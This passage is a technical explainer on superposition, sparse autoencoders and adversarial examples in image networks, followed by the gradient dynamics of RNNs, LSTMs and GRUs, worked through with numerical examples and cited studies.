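A unit can be polysemantic even when the network has already learned to separate the features it responds to. In the layer mixed4c of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a unit that detects cars from windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no such unit, because the weights spread the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs.

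Later layers can still tell cars from dogs. Suppose units A, B and C each detect a different breed of dog with an activation of 1, and a car activates all three at 0.6. A later unit that computes ReLU(A + B + C − 1) outputs 0.8 for a car and 0 for any one dog. Another that computes ReLU(A − B − C) outputs 1 for the first breed and 0 for a car. These outputs become unreliable when a dog and a car appear together. With the first breed and a car, the activations are 1.6, 0.6 and 0.6, so the car unit's output rises to 1.8 and the dog unit's output falls to 0.4. Olah and colleagues suggest that sharing units in this way frees others for more important tasks, as long as cars and dogs rarely occur together.

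### Five features in two dimensions

The superposition hypothesis extends this idea to whole layers. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested it on networks small enough to inspect completely. The input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise lies between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the n values into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then reconstruct them:

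h = Wx
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The loss weights each feature's squared error by the feature's importance. Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The matrix WᵀW contains the inner product of every pair of directions, which measures how much they overlap. If two directions are at right angles, their inner product is zero and neither feature affects the reading of the other, but at any other angle the two features interfere.

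How the network represents five features in two dimensions depends on their sparsity. When all the features are usually active, it gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it keeps four features, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, and their directions form a regular pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72° apart, so if each has a length of 1, their inner product is cos 72° ≈ 0.31. Directions that are not neighbours are 144° apart, with an inner product of about −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, its two neighbours therefore each get a false reading of 0.31 and the other two get −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings, and a bias of −0.31 removes the positive ones:

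| Active features, each with a value of 1 | WᵀWx | Output with a bias of −0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31) | (0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | (1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50) | (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | (0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50) | (0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0) |

In the first case, the network loses some accuracy because the bias also lowers the correct reading. In the last case, it misses both features that are present and detects one that is absent.

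No other arrangement of five unit-length directions has less total overlap. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give a lower bound of n(n − m)/m on the sum of the squared inner products over all ordered pairs of different directions. For five directions in two dimensions (n = 5, m = 2), the bound is 7.5, which the pentagon reaches.

### Why sparsity makes sharing worthwhile

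Interference matters only when features are active together. If each of the five features is active half the time, two or more are active in 81% of inputs. If each is active 10% of the time (90% sparsity), this falls to 8%.

Shi and colleagues work out the trade-off for two features in one dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A network that stores only the first feature makes an error whenever the second is active, so its expected squared error is p. A network that gives the features opposite directions stores the first minus the second, and ReLU recovers both unless they are active together. When they are, they cancel and the network misses both, so its expected squared error is 2p². At p = 0.1, the errors are 0.1 and 0.02. Sharing the dimension gives a lower error whenever p is below one half.

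Larger layers give features much more room to share units. A space with m dimensions holds only m directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with m.

The two-feature example also shows a weakness of linear probes. The best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a readout with ReLU becomes nearly perfect as p shrinks. A poor linear probe result therefore doesn't prove that a layer lacks a feature.

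Elhage and colleagues show that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but they write that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Polysemantic units can also occur without superposition. In the earlier example of rotated fur and wheel units, both new units responded to both fur and wheels, but the directions for the two features were still at right angles.

### Sparse autoencoders

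In the toy model the researchers can read the feature directions from W. In a trained CNN they have to estimate them from activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder. It rewrites a layer's activation vector h as a sum of a few directions dᵢ from a learned set that is larger than the number of units. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use the basic form:

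z = ReLU(Eh + c)
h′ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D
loss = ‖h − h′‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |z_D|)

E and c are trained weights and biases, and z contains the activations of the D learned features. The first part of the loss penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The second part, the sparsity penalty, discourages using many features, and λ sets its strength.

The pentagon shows why the penalty is necessary. If only feature 1 is active, h equals d₁, but it also equals 1.62d₂ + 1.62d₅. Both reconstruct h perfectly, but the first has a penalty of λ and the second has a penalty of 3.24λ, so training favours the correct one.

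The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate the feature's value. With only d₁ in use, the loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. If λ is 0.2, the autoencoder gives 0.9 for a feature whose true value is 1. A common alternative is to drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values of z.

### InceptionV1 with learned directions

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1. Each input was the vector of channel activations at a single image position. Some of the learned features were curve detectors that filled gaps between the known ones, and in tests with drawn curves they responded to orientation much as the known ones do.

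The autoencoders also separated the meanings of some confusing units. One unit in the second layer, which the Circuits project could not categorise, contributed to features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and complex Gabor patterns. A boundary detector that responded more strongly to fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and a fur-specific one.

Unit 359 of mixed3b, which responds to curves in two very different orientations, split less cleanly. The autoencoder found one feature for each curve and a third for both. Gorton suspected that the third was a mistake and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation fell for the combined feature and rose for the two single-curve features. This fits Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the result depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

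Many features in mixed3b are spread over several branches. Gorton first trained the mixed3b autoencoder only on the branch with 5×5 kernels, expecting each feature to stay within the branch that suited it best. In later autoencoders trained on all the branches together, the most concentrated feature had about 80% of its positive weight in the 5×5 branch, while others had almost none there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated. An autoencoder trained on one branch can therefore fail to separate features that also use other branches.

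Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, continued with the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. Each autoencoder covered a whole layer and kept 32 features active at a time. In mixed4a, features of the 5×5 branch responded to complex shapes. From mixed4b on, they mostly responded to animals, at first in particular poses or positions and later of particular species. Colour features in mixed4d relied heavily on the 1×1 branch.

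Bozoukov also traced a path from features for left-facing and right-facing animals in mixed4b to an animal-face feature in mixed4c, and from there to features for dog fur and legs. About 40% of the face feature's norm, or vector length, was in the 5×5 branch, which Bozoukov counts as specialization. But that branch has 64 of the layer's 512 channels, so if the 40% is a ratio of vector lengths, a feature spread evenly over the layer would have √(64/512), or about 35%, of its norm there. The colour and animal examples suggest a real tendency to specialize, but the 40% figure adds little evidence for it.

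### Splitting a channel by its inputs

An autoencoder describes activations without changing the network. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) instead restructured the network to split a polysemantic channel into several. They reasoned that if a channel responds to two unrelated things, the two responses probably depend on different channels in the previous layer.

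Channel 1660 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 responds to digital clocks and cauliflowers. For each of these classes, researchers calculated how much every earlier channel contributed on average to channel 1660's response. The two lists of contributions had a cosine similarity of 0.47, where 1 would mean the same pattern. The researchers treated any value below 0.5 as a sign that the channel had two meanings.

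They then sorted the incoming weights into those mainly for clocks (P), those mainly for cauliflowers (Q) and the rest (R). One new channel uses P and R, and another uses Q and R. Since R now counts twice, a third channel uses only R and the network subtracts it:

(P + R) + (Q + R) − R = P + Q + R

The sum equals the original channel's input, so the network's predictions stay the same. Across all the channels that Hesse and colleagues split in this layer, the channel for the first concept averaged 114% of the original activation on images of its own class and −9% on images of the other. The channel for the second concept averaged 125% and −21%.

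This reduces the 25-connections problem, because each new channel has its own incoming weights. But the method finds meanings only by comparing output classes, so it would miss a channel like 4e:55, which responds to cat faces and cat legs from the same classes. Different inputs also don't prove different meanings, since a channel could detect one concept from different parts in different classes.

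### Do the learned features belong to the network?

A learned feature can be easy to describe and still come from the autoencoder rather than the network. Shi and colleagues list instability as a documented failure of autoencoders, since those with different random starting weights can find different features. An autoencoder may also split one feature of the network into several. The survey cites an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests. A good score on these tests is therefore weak evidence that the directions come from the network.

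Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of toy networks on the same 64 features from different starting weights. The two networks in each pair represented many of the same features but mixed them differently, so almost no unit in one had a correlation above 0.5 with a unit in the other. Some mismatch is inevitable when units mix features. For example, a unit that mixes three independent features equally has a correlation of only 1/√3, or about 0.58, with a unit that represents one of them.

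The researchers then trained a separate autoencoder on each network and matched the learned features instead of the units. The match improved greatly for networks with 16 and 32 units but got worse for networks with 8, perhaps because these had fewer features in common. Deep layers of CNN-style image networks trained on ImageNet also matched better this way. If autoencoders produced arbitrary features, training a separate one on each network should not improve the match. But the match remained imperfect, so the result supports only some of the learned features.

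### Curved surfaces and polytopes

Some properties may not have a single direction. A curve's orientation, for example, is an angle that returns to its starting point after a full turn, so its values form a circle. A network could represent it with two directions, one for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine, or with many overlapping detectors around the circle. The curve detectors that Gorton added might then be more pieces of one circular feature rather than separate features that had been missing.

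*Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a 2026 post by the interpretability company Goodfire, examines how autoencoders represent such shapes. On artificial data, the autoencoders sometimes used a different direction for each point on a curved surface and sometimes a few shared directions for the whole surface. On real networks, they fell between these two patterns, with each direction covering a region of the surface. In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, for example, one feature covered the cold end of a temperature scale and another the hot end. Grouping features by how their activity depended on one another recovered many of the full shapes. Autoencoders can therefore be useful for curved representations, but labelling their features one at a time hides the overall structure.

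In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection to treating features as directions. If a feature is a direction, increasing its activation should change only its strength. With ReLU, it can also change the direction of the next layer's activations. Suppose two units in that layer compute ReLU(a) and ReLU(2a − 3). As a grows from 1 to 2 to 4, their activations go from (1, 0) to (2, 1) to (4, 5). When the researchers scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network's classification changed to cheetah.

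"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposes describing the network by polytopes, which are regions of activation space in which the same later ReLUs are on. Within one polytope, the rest of the network is a fixed weighted sum plus constants, so a direction has the same meaning throughout it. But the number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of units, which makes them much harder to work with.

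Black and colleagues tested the idea on InceptionV1. As they predicted, polytope boundaries were slightly denser, per unit of distance, between images of different classes than between images of the same class. They also expected scaled-up activations to change class where boundaries were dense, but many changes happened where boundaries were sparse. In both InceptionV1 and a language model, many directions found by a standard method of splitting activations into parts had one clear meaning across polytopes. The objection therefore limits how far one can scale a direction and still trust its label, but it does not rule out directions as features.

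### Adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a network misclassify them. Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition helps to cause them, and Gorton and Lewis developed the argument in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). Suppose 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. Raising one of them by 0.05 changes the target's reading by 0.005, which a bias can suppress. Raising all 100 by the same amount changes it by 0.5. Ordinary photographs rarely activate so many interfering features together, but an attacker can choose a change that does.

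Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition makes models easier to attack, using toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Making the features sparser increased superposition and made the models easier to attack, except that robustness temporarily improved when features formed opposite pairs. They then ran the reverse experiment, using adversarial training, which includes attacked inputs in the training data. This made the models more robust and reduced the number of features per dimension.

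For real CNNs, they had only indirect measures. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained ResNet-18s more accurately than those of ordinary ones. They interpret this as less superposition in the adversarially trained networks. In the network's last stage, a strong attack raised the average number of active autoencoder features from 126 to 351, while a weaker, single-step attack raised it only to 128.

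The better reconstruction could also mean that robust networks represent less information. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found something like this in the same kind of toy model. With 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training dropped exactly the weak ones. However, the strong features were 30 times as large, so this result may depend heavily on how the data was designed.

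Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report the most precise test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in the input, while representing the classes in fewer dimensions than there were classes. The most efficient way for an attacker to switch the network's answer from class j to class k is to change each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and wₖ − wⱼ, where wⱼ and wₖ are the directions of the two classes.

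In the pentagon, an attack from class 1 to class 2 would change the evidence for classes 1 to 5 in the proportions −0.69, 0.69, 1.12, 0 and −1.12. The largest changes are to the evidence for classes 3 and 5, neither of which is involved in the mistake. This may be why adversarial changes look like noise. If all the directions were at right angles, the attack would change only the evidence for classes 1 and 2.

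Attacks found by gradient ascent closely followed the predicted pattern, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the training data led different networks to arrange their features in the same way, 98% of attacks on one also worked on another, compared with 5% when the arrangements varied. When there were as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

The prediction was less accurate for image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers that sorted photographs into ten classes. With two dimensions in that layer, the correlation between predicted and actual effects on the uninvolved classes was 0.89, but classification accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, classification accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but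 is not the only possible cause.

Bereska and colleagues found evidence against a simple link between the two. They estimated the number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's total activation was spread over its learned features. Four equally active features count as four, but if one dominates, the count is closer to one. Across several architectures, including CNNs, adversarial training sometimes increased this number while making the network more robust, specifically when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity. With harder tasks or smaller networks, the number fell, as Gorton and Lewis would expect.

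Robustness therefore does not always require fewer features. It may depend more on how the features overlap, since Gorton and Lewis also found that some toy models were more robust than others with the same amount of superposition. To test this in a CNN, researchers would need to change how its features overlap without changing what it represents, and Gorton and Lewis had no method for controlling superposition in real networks.

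## How recurrent networks and LSTMs carry information through time

Units in recurrent networks can be polysemantic too, and they are also hard to interpret because their activations depend on earlier inputs as well as the current one. To interpret a unit, one has to know how information from those earlier inputs reaches it.

### The recurrent update

At time step t, a simple RNN combines the new input x_t with its previous hidden state h_(t−1):

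h_t = φ(W h_(t−1) + U x_t + b)

The matrix W contains the weights between hidden units, U the weights from the input, and b the biases. The function φ is usually tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The starting state h_0 is usually all zeros. Over three steps, the network computes:

h_1 = φ(W h_0 + U x_1 + b)
h_2 = φ(W h_1 + U x_2 + b)
h_3 = φ(W h_2 + U x_3 + b)

Writing the steps out like this is called unrolling, and it gives a three-layer network in which every layer has the same weights and receives a new input. A 1,000-word text gives a 1,000-layer network with the same number of weights.

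Suppose the network has one hidden unit with w = 0.5, u = 1, b = 0 and no φ. For the inputs 4, 2 and 1, the hidden state is 4, then 0.5 × 4 + 2 = 4, then 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3. The final 3 is the sum of a quarter of the first input, half of the second and all of the third. The inputs 0, 0 and 3 also lead to a final state of 3, so we can't tell from the state alone which sequence the network read.

### Backpropagation through time

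Training an RNN means running back-propagation on the unrolled network, a method called backpropagation through time. Because W appears in every layer, its gradient is a sum over all the steps at which it was used. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the gradient of the loss at step t, L_t, in this form:

∂L_t/∂W = Σ_(k≤t) (∂L_t/∂h_t) · (∂h_t/∂h_k) · (∂⁺h_k/∂W)

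The last factor is the immediate effect of W on h_k, with h_(k−1) held fixed. The middle factor carries that effect forward from step k to step t, and the first factor converts it into a change in the loss. If every step has a loss, the total gradient is the sum of these expressions over t.

In the one-unit example, the immediate derivative of each state with respect to w is the previous state. For h_3, the use of w at step 3 contributes h_2 = 4, its use at step 2 contributes 0.5 × h_1 = 2, and its use at step 1 contributes nothing because h_0 is zero. The total derivative is 6. Differentiating h_3 = w²x_1 + wx_2 + x_3 directly gives the same result, 2wx_1 + x_2 = 4 + 2 = 6.

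With many units, the effect of one state on the next is a matrix, called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which unit i at step t changes when unit j at step t − 1 changes slightly. For the simple RNN,

J_t = ∂h_t/∂h_(t−1) = diag(φ′(a_t)) W, where a_t = W h_(t−1) + U x_t + b

Here diag(φ′(a_t)) is a matrix with the slope of φ for each unit on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. By the chain rule, the effect across many steps is the product of the Jacobians in between:

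∂h_t/∂h_k = J_t J_(t−1) … J_(k+1)

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

A signal multiplied by 0.9 at each step shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size after 100 steps, while one multiplied by 1.1 grows by a factor of about 14,000. Researchers call these the vanishing and exploding gradient problems. In a deep CNN, a factor below 1 in one layer can offset a factor above 1 in another, but an RNN applies the same W at every step. Both problems can occur at once. If W multiplies one unit by 0.9 and another by 1.1, the gradient vanishes along one direction and explodes along the other.

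Sepp Hochreiter analysed the problem in his 1991 thesis. Hochreiter (1998) explains in *Recurrent Neural Net Learning and Vanishing Gradient* that an error signal is multiplied by a weight and by the slope of φ at every step it travels back. Many networks then used the logistic sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), whose slope is at most 0.25. With a weight of 2, each step multiplies the signal by at most 0.5, so less than 0.001 of the signal remains after ten steps.

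Only weights above 4 could keep the gradient from shrinking along a single path, but large weights usually push units towards the flat ends of the sigmoid, where the slope is close to zero. A higher learning rate doesn't help, because it enlarges the signals from recent and distant steps by the same factor. The terms for recent steps still dominate the sum in the gradient, as El Hihi and Bengio point out in *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*. The total gradient may therefore look normal even when the network learns nothing about distant inputs.

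Pascanu and colleagues give a general condition for vanishing gradients. If γ is the steepest slope of φ, gradients must vanish when W stretches every vector by a factor of less than 1/γ. That limit is 1 for tanh and 4 for the sigmoid. The paper states the condition in terms of W's largest eigenvalue, but the proof relies on the largest stretch, which can be greater. Gradients can explode only if the largest stretch exceeds the limit, but even then they may not, because φ may be nearly flat at the values the units take.

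Bengio, Simard and Frasconi (1994) showed in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* that the problem comes partly from storing information reliably. They studied a single tanh unit connected to itself with weight w. If w is above 1, the unit has one positive and one negative value to which it returns after small disturbances, so it can store one bit. But because these disturbances die out, small changes in the past hardly affect the present, and the gradient, which measures that effect, is small.

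For w = 1.25, the stable values are about ±0.71. Near them, each step multiplies a small change by 1.25 × (1 − 0.71²), or about 0.62, so only about 0.00007 of the change remains after 20 steps. At w = 2, the memory resists larger disturbances, but the factor falls to about 0.17. Bengio and colleagues proved that the same trade-off applies to larger networks that store information in this way. In their experiments, gradient descent rarely succeeded on long sequences, even with one unit.

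### Gradient clipping

Exploding gradients are easier to deal with. Suppose a unit computes h_100 = w^100 h_0 with h_0 = 1. The derivative with respect to w is 100w^99, which is about 0.003 at w = 0.9 and about 1.25 million at w = 1.1. The loss can therefore be almost flat in one region and very steep nearby. A gradient step taken in the steep region may move the weights far from any good solution.

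Pascanu and colleagues limit the length of the step. If the gradient vector g is longer than a chosen threshold, they replace it with

g × threshold/‖g‖

With a threshold of 1, clipping shrinks the gradient (30, 40), which has length 50, to (0.6, 0.8) without changing its direction. An earlier version by Tomas Mikolov clipped each component separately, which would give (1, 1) and change the direction, though the two versions worked about equally well in practice.

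In a network that predicted the next character of a text, gradient clipping reduced the test loss from 1.50 to 1.42 bits per character. It also reduced the training loss, so it helped the network learn rather than avoid overfitting. But Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, found that clipping to the range from −1 to 1 made a speech recognizer worse, perhaps because the range was too narrow.

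Clipping cannot restore a gradient that has vanished. Pascanu and colleagues trained a network to report the order of two symbols, one at the beginning and one in the middle of a long sequence. On sequences longer than 20 steps, training failed with or without clipping. When they combined clipping with a penalty in the loss for error signals that shrank or grew while passing backward through the sequence, training succeeded every time on sequences of up to 200 steps.

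### The LSTM's memory cell

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, changed the architecture instead. For an error signal to pass unchanged through a unit connected to itself, the slope of the unit's activation function φ times its self-weight must equal 1 at every step. A linear unit with a self-weight of exactly 1 meets this condition and keeps its value. They called this unit the constant error carousel.

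Such a unit is difficult to use as a memory. The same incoming weight has to let in the inputs worth storing and keep out all the others, and the same outgoing weight has to deliver the stored value when it is useful and suppress it when it is not. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added gates, units whose activations multiply other signals. The standard LSTM today computes:

i_t = σ(W_i h_(t−1) + U_i x_t + b_i)
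f_t = σ(W_f h_(t−1) + U_f x_t + b_f)
o_t = σ(W_o h_(t−1) + U_o x_t + b_o)
g_t = tanh(W_g h_(t−1) + U_g x_t + b_g)
c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ g_t
h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying two vectors element by element. The vector c_t is the cell state, the LSTM's long-term memory, and g_t contains the new values it might store. The three gates always lie between 0 and 1:

- The input gate, i_t, sets how much of g_t enters the cell. At 0, the current input leaves the memory untouched.
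- The forget gate, f_t, sets how much of the old cell state remains. At 1 the cell keeps everything, and at 0 it starts afresh.
- The output gate, o_t, sets how much of the cell appears in the hidden state, which is all that the gates at the next step and the rest of the network can see. At 0, the cell keeps its content but hides it.

If an LSTM cell has an old state of 2, a forget gate of 0.9, an input gate of 0.5 and a new value of −0.4, its new state is 0.9 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 1.6. With an output gate of 0.25, the hidden state is 0.25 × tanh(1.6), or about 0.23. Someone who inspected only the hidden state would see a weak activation and miss the large stored value.

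### Why the additive update preserves a signal

In a simple RNN, everything the network remembers must pass through W and φ at each step. The LSTM's cell state avoids both. If we hold the gates and g_t fixed, the derivative of c_t with respect to c_(t−1) is f_t, so the fraction of the signal that survives many steps is the product of the forget gates. A forget gate that stays at 0.99 keeps about 37% of the signal after 100 steps.

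This works only if the gate is very close to 1. With small random weights and a bias of zero, it starts near 0.5. Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures*, recommend a starting bias of 1 or 2, which makes a large difference over ten steps but not enough over 100:

| Bias of the forget gate | Gate value | Signal left after 10 steps | Signal left after 100 steps |
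|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.000003 |
| 4.6 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

Training can raise the forget gate further. Jozefowicz and colleagues state that the LSTM's "gradient cannot vanish", but this is true only while the forget gates stay near 1. Gradients can still explode, because the cell state affects later gates through h and the recurrent weight matrices. *FlashRNN* (2024), which describes fast software for recurrent networks, says this is rarely a problem in practice, but the software has an option to clip, after every time step, the part of the gradient that passes through those matrices.

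Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested their design on two sequences that differed only in their first and last symbols, so a network had to remember the first symbol to predict the last. A conventional network with one recurrent unit learned the task in up to 78% of runs when the delay was four steps, but never when it was ten. When the researchers replaced that unit with a memory cell and an input gate, the network succeeded in every run with a delay of 100 steps, after an average of 5,040 training sequences. Conventional networks still failed at that delay after five million sequences.

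### The forget gate and other revisions

The 1997 LSTM had no forget gate. Its cells added new values to the old state without discounting it, equivalent to setting f_t to 1 in the modern equations. If a cell adds 0.1 at each of 100 steps, its state reaches 10, where tanh is almost exactly 1 and nearly flat. The output then barely responds to anything new. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber started the input gates near zero to limit this drift. They also reset the network after every training sequence.

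*Learning to Forget* (Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins, 2000) added the forget gate to handle continuous streams of input with no marked boundaries between sequences. The original LSTM failed on continuous versions of standard tests, but the version with forget gates solved them easily.

To find out which parts an LSTM needs, Greff and colleagues removed or changed one at a time and trained 5,400 networks. The table compares the best tenth of the runs for each change with the best tenth for the standard design:

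| Change | Speech | Handwriting | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forget gate | worse | worse | worse |
| No tanh on the cell's output | worse | worse | worse |
| No input gate | worse | worse | no significant change |
| No output gate | worse | worse | no significant change |
| Forget gate fixed at 1 minus the input gate | no significant change | no significant change | no significant change |

Jozefowicz and colleagues also found that the forget gate mattered greatly, except in language modelling, but that the output gate was unimportant. Greff and colleagues used speech and handwriting data, which consist of continuous measurements, while Jozefowicz and colleagues mostly used characters and words. The output gate may therefore matter more for continuous signals, as Greff and colleagues suggest. Someone inspecting an LSTM can infer little about a gate's importance from its importance in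 another network.

### The GRU

Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues introduced the gated recurrent unit (GRU) in 2014. It has no separate cell state and uses two gates instead of three:

r_t = σ(W_r h_(t−1) + U_r x_t + b_r)
z_t = σ(W_z h_(t−1) + U_z x_t + b_z)
h̃_t = tanh(W_h (r_t ⊙ h_(t−1)) + U_h x_t + b_h)
h_t = z_t ⊙ h_(t−1) + (1 − z_t) ⊙ h̃_t

The update gate, z_t, combines the jobs of the forget and input gates, so a GRU unit can add new information only by discarding the same share of the old. If z_t stays at 0.99, the unit keeps 37% of its original content after 100 steps, as in the LSTM. The reset gate, r_t, controls how much of the old state goes into the proposed new value, h̃_t. Since h_t is a weighted average of the old state and a number between −1 and 1, it cannot leave that range.

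A layer with 100 hidden units and 50 inputs has 15,100 weights and biases in a simple RNN, 45,300 in a GRU and 60,400 in an LSTM. In Jozefowicz and colleagues' tests, the GRU did better than the LSTM on nearly every task except language modelling, but the LSTM nearly matched the GRU when its forget gates started with a bias of 1. The GRU is easier to inspect in one respect, because its hidden state is its entire memory. An LSTM with n cells carries 2n numbers from step to step, and its hidden state may not show what the cells contain.

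### One LSTM cell that tracks quotation marks

A single LSTM cell can remember whether a quotation is open, even when the text uses the same straight mark to open and close it. Let x_t be 1 if the current character is a quotation mark and 0 otherwise. A cell state of 1 means "open" and −1 means "closed". The following weights, chosen by hand, do the job:

f_t = σ(10 − 20x_t)
i_t = σ(−10 + 20x_t)
o_t = σ(10)
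g_t = tanh(−4h_(t−1))

For an ordinary character, the forget gate is almost 1 and the input gate almost 0, so the cell keeps its state. For a quotation mark, the gates swap values and the cell replaces its state with g_t, which has the opposite sign to the old hidden state. Starting from "closed", with c = −1 and h = −0.76, the cell processes the end of a short sentence as follows:

| Character | f_t | i_t | g_t | c_t | h_t |
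|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.76 |
| " | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| n | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| o | 1.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| " | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.76 |
| . | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | −0.76 |

The memory depends on gates that are almost fully open or shut. With these weights, the cell state falls only to about 0.91 after 1,000 characters inside a quotation. Replacing 10 and 20 with 3 and 6 in the forget and input gates makes it fall to about 0.2 after ten characters. But gates this close to 0 or 1 learn slowly, because the slope of a sigmoid gate with value s is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at s = 0.5 and about 0.01 at s = 0.99. Training may therefore produce a less tidy solution or spread the information over several cells, although some trained networks contain units that track quotations.

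The cell also shows how an LSTM can deal with Bengio and colleagues' trade-off. Between quotation marks, the cell does not correct errors. If something disturbs its state from 1 to 0.8, the state stays near 0.8, so the gradient also survives. The next quotation mark resets the state to almost exactly −1, which removes the error and nearly all of the gradient, because a small change in the old state changes the new one by only about 1.5% as much.

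### What recurrence does to inspection

A simple RNN uses the same weights at every time step, so one with 100 hidden units has only 10,000 recurrent weights to study, however long the sequence is. But each weight only describes how one unit affects another from one step to the next. Over ten steps, a signal can get from one unit to another along 100⁹ different paths, and the activation slopes or gate values along each path depend on the input.

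The state is harder to read than the weights because it mixes old and new information. After the letter "n", the quotation cell's state is 1 inside a quotation and −1 outside, so a list of the characters on which the cell is most active would be a jumble of letters, spaces and punctuation. A researcher has to look at the text before each character to find the pattern. In the one-unit example, the final state does not identify the input sequence, because 4, 2, 1 and 0, 0, 3 end in the same state.

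Ablation also becomes more complicated. Changing the quotation cell from 1 to −1 at the letter "n" may have little effect on the network's prediction of the next letter, but several words later the network may fail to close the quotation. Setting the cell to zero, the usual method, would be misleading. Zero is halfway between "open" and "closed", and if the cell state is exactly zero at one step, g_t is also zero at every later step. The cell then stays at zero through all later quotation marks, so a single intervention would permanently disable it, which is a much larger effect than removing one stored bit.

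Gradients do not reliably trace such delayed effects. *Natural Language Understanding with Distributed Representation* (2015) notes that, during training, a near-zero gradient between a distant input and an output may mean that the two are unrelated or that the network has not yet learned the relationship. In a trained network, the gradient can also be near zero when the network has learned the relationship. After two quotation marks, the derivative of the cell's final state with respect to its original state is only about 0.0002, yet changing the original state from "closed" to "open" would reverse the final state.

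## What recurrent units store

LSTMs trained on ordinary text can learn cells much like the hand-built quotation cell. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character in Tolstoy's *War and Peace* or the Linux kernel's source code. They then coloured the text by each cell's activation and looked for patterns.

One cell was active inside quotation marks. Another started each line at a high value and fell with every character until the line ended. In the source code, some cells tracked comments, the condition after an "if", or the depth of indentation. These are selected examples from networks with hundreds of cells, many of which showed no pattern the researchers could interpret.

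The quotation cell kept its value for about 230 characters, although gradients never travelled back more than 100 characters in training. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that it learned from short quotations and then generalized to longer ones. They also found cells whose forget gates were almost always above 0.9, and they call these cells nearly perfect integrators. A threshold of 0.9 is too low to show long memory, since a gate has to stay at about 0.997 to keep half of a cell's content for 230 characters.

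Colouring text by a cell's activation does not show whether the network uses that cell. The best network predicted the novel better than a model limited to the last 20 characters (a loss of 1.08 against 1.20), which is indirect evidence that the networks use more distant text.

### One unit for sentiment

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon reviews. They fitted a linear classifier to the final cell states to separate positive from negative reviews. On film reviews from IMDB, a simple threshold on a single unit was right 92.30% of the time, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

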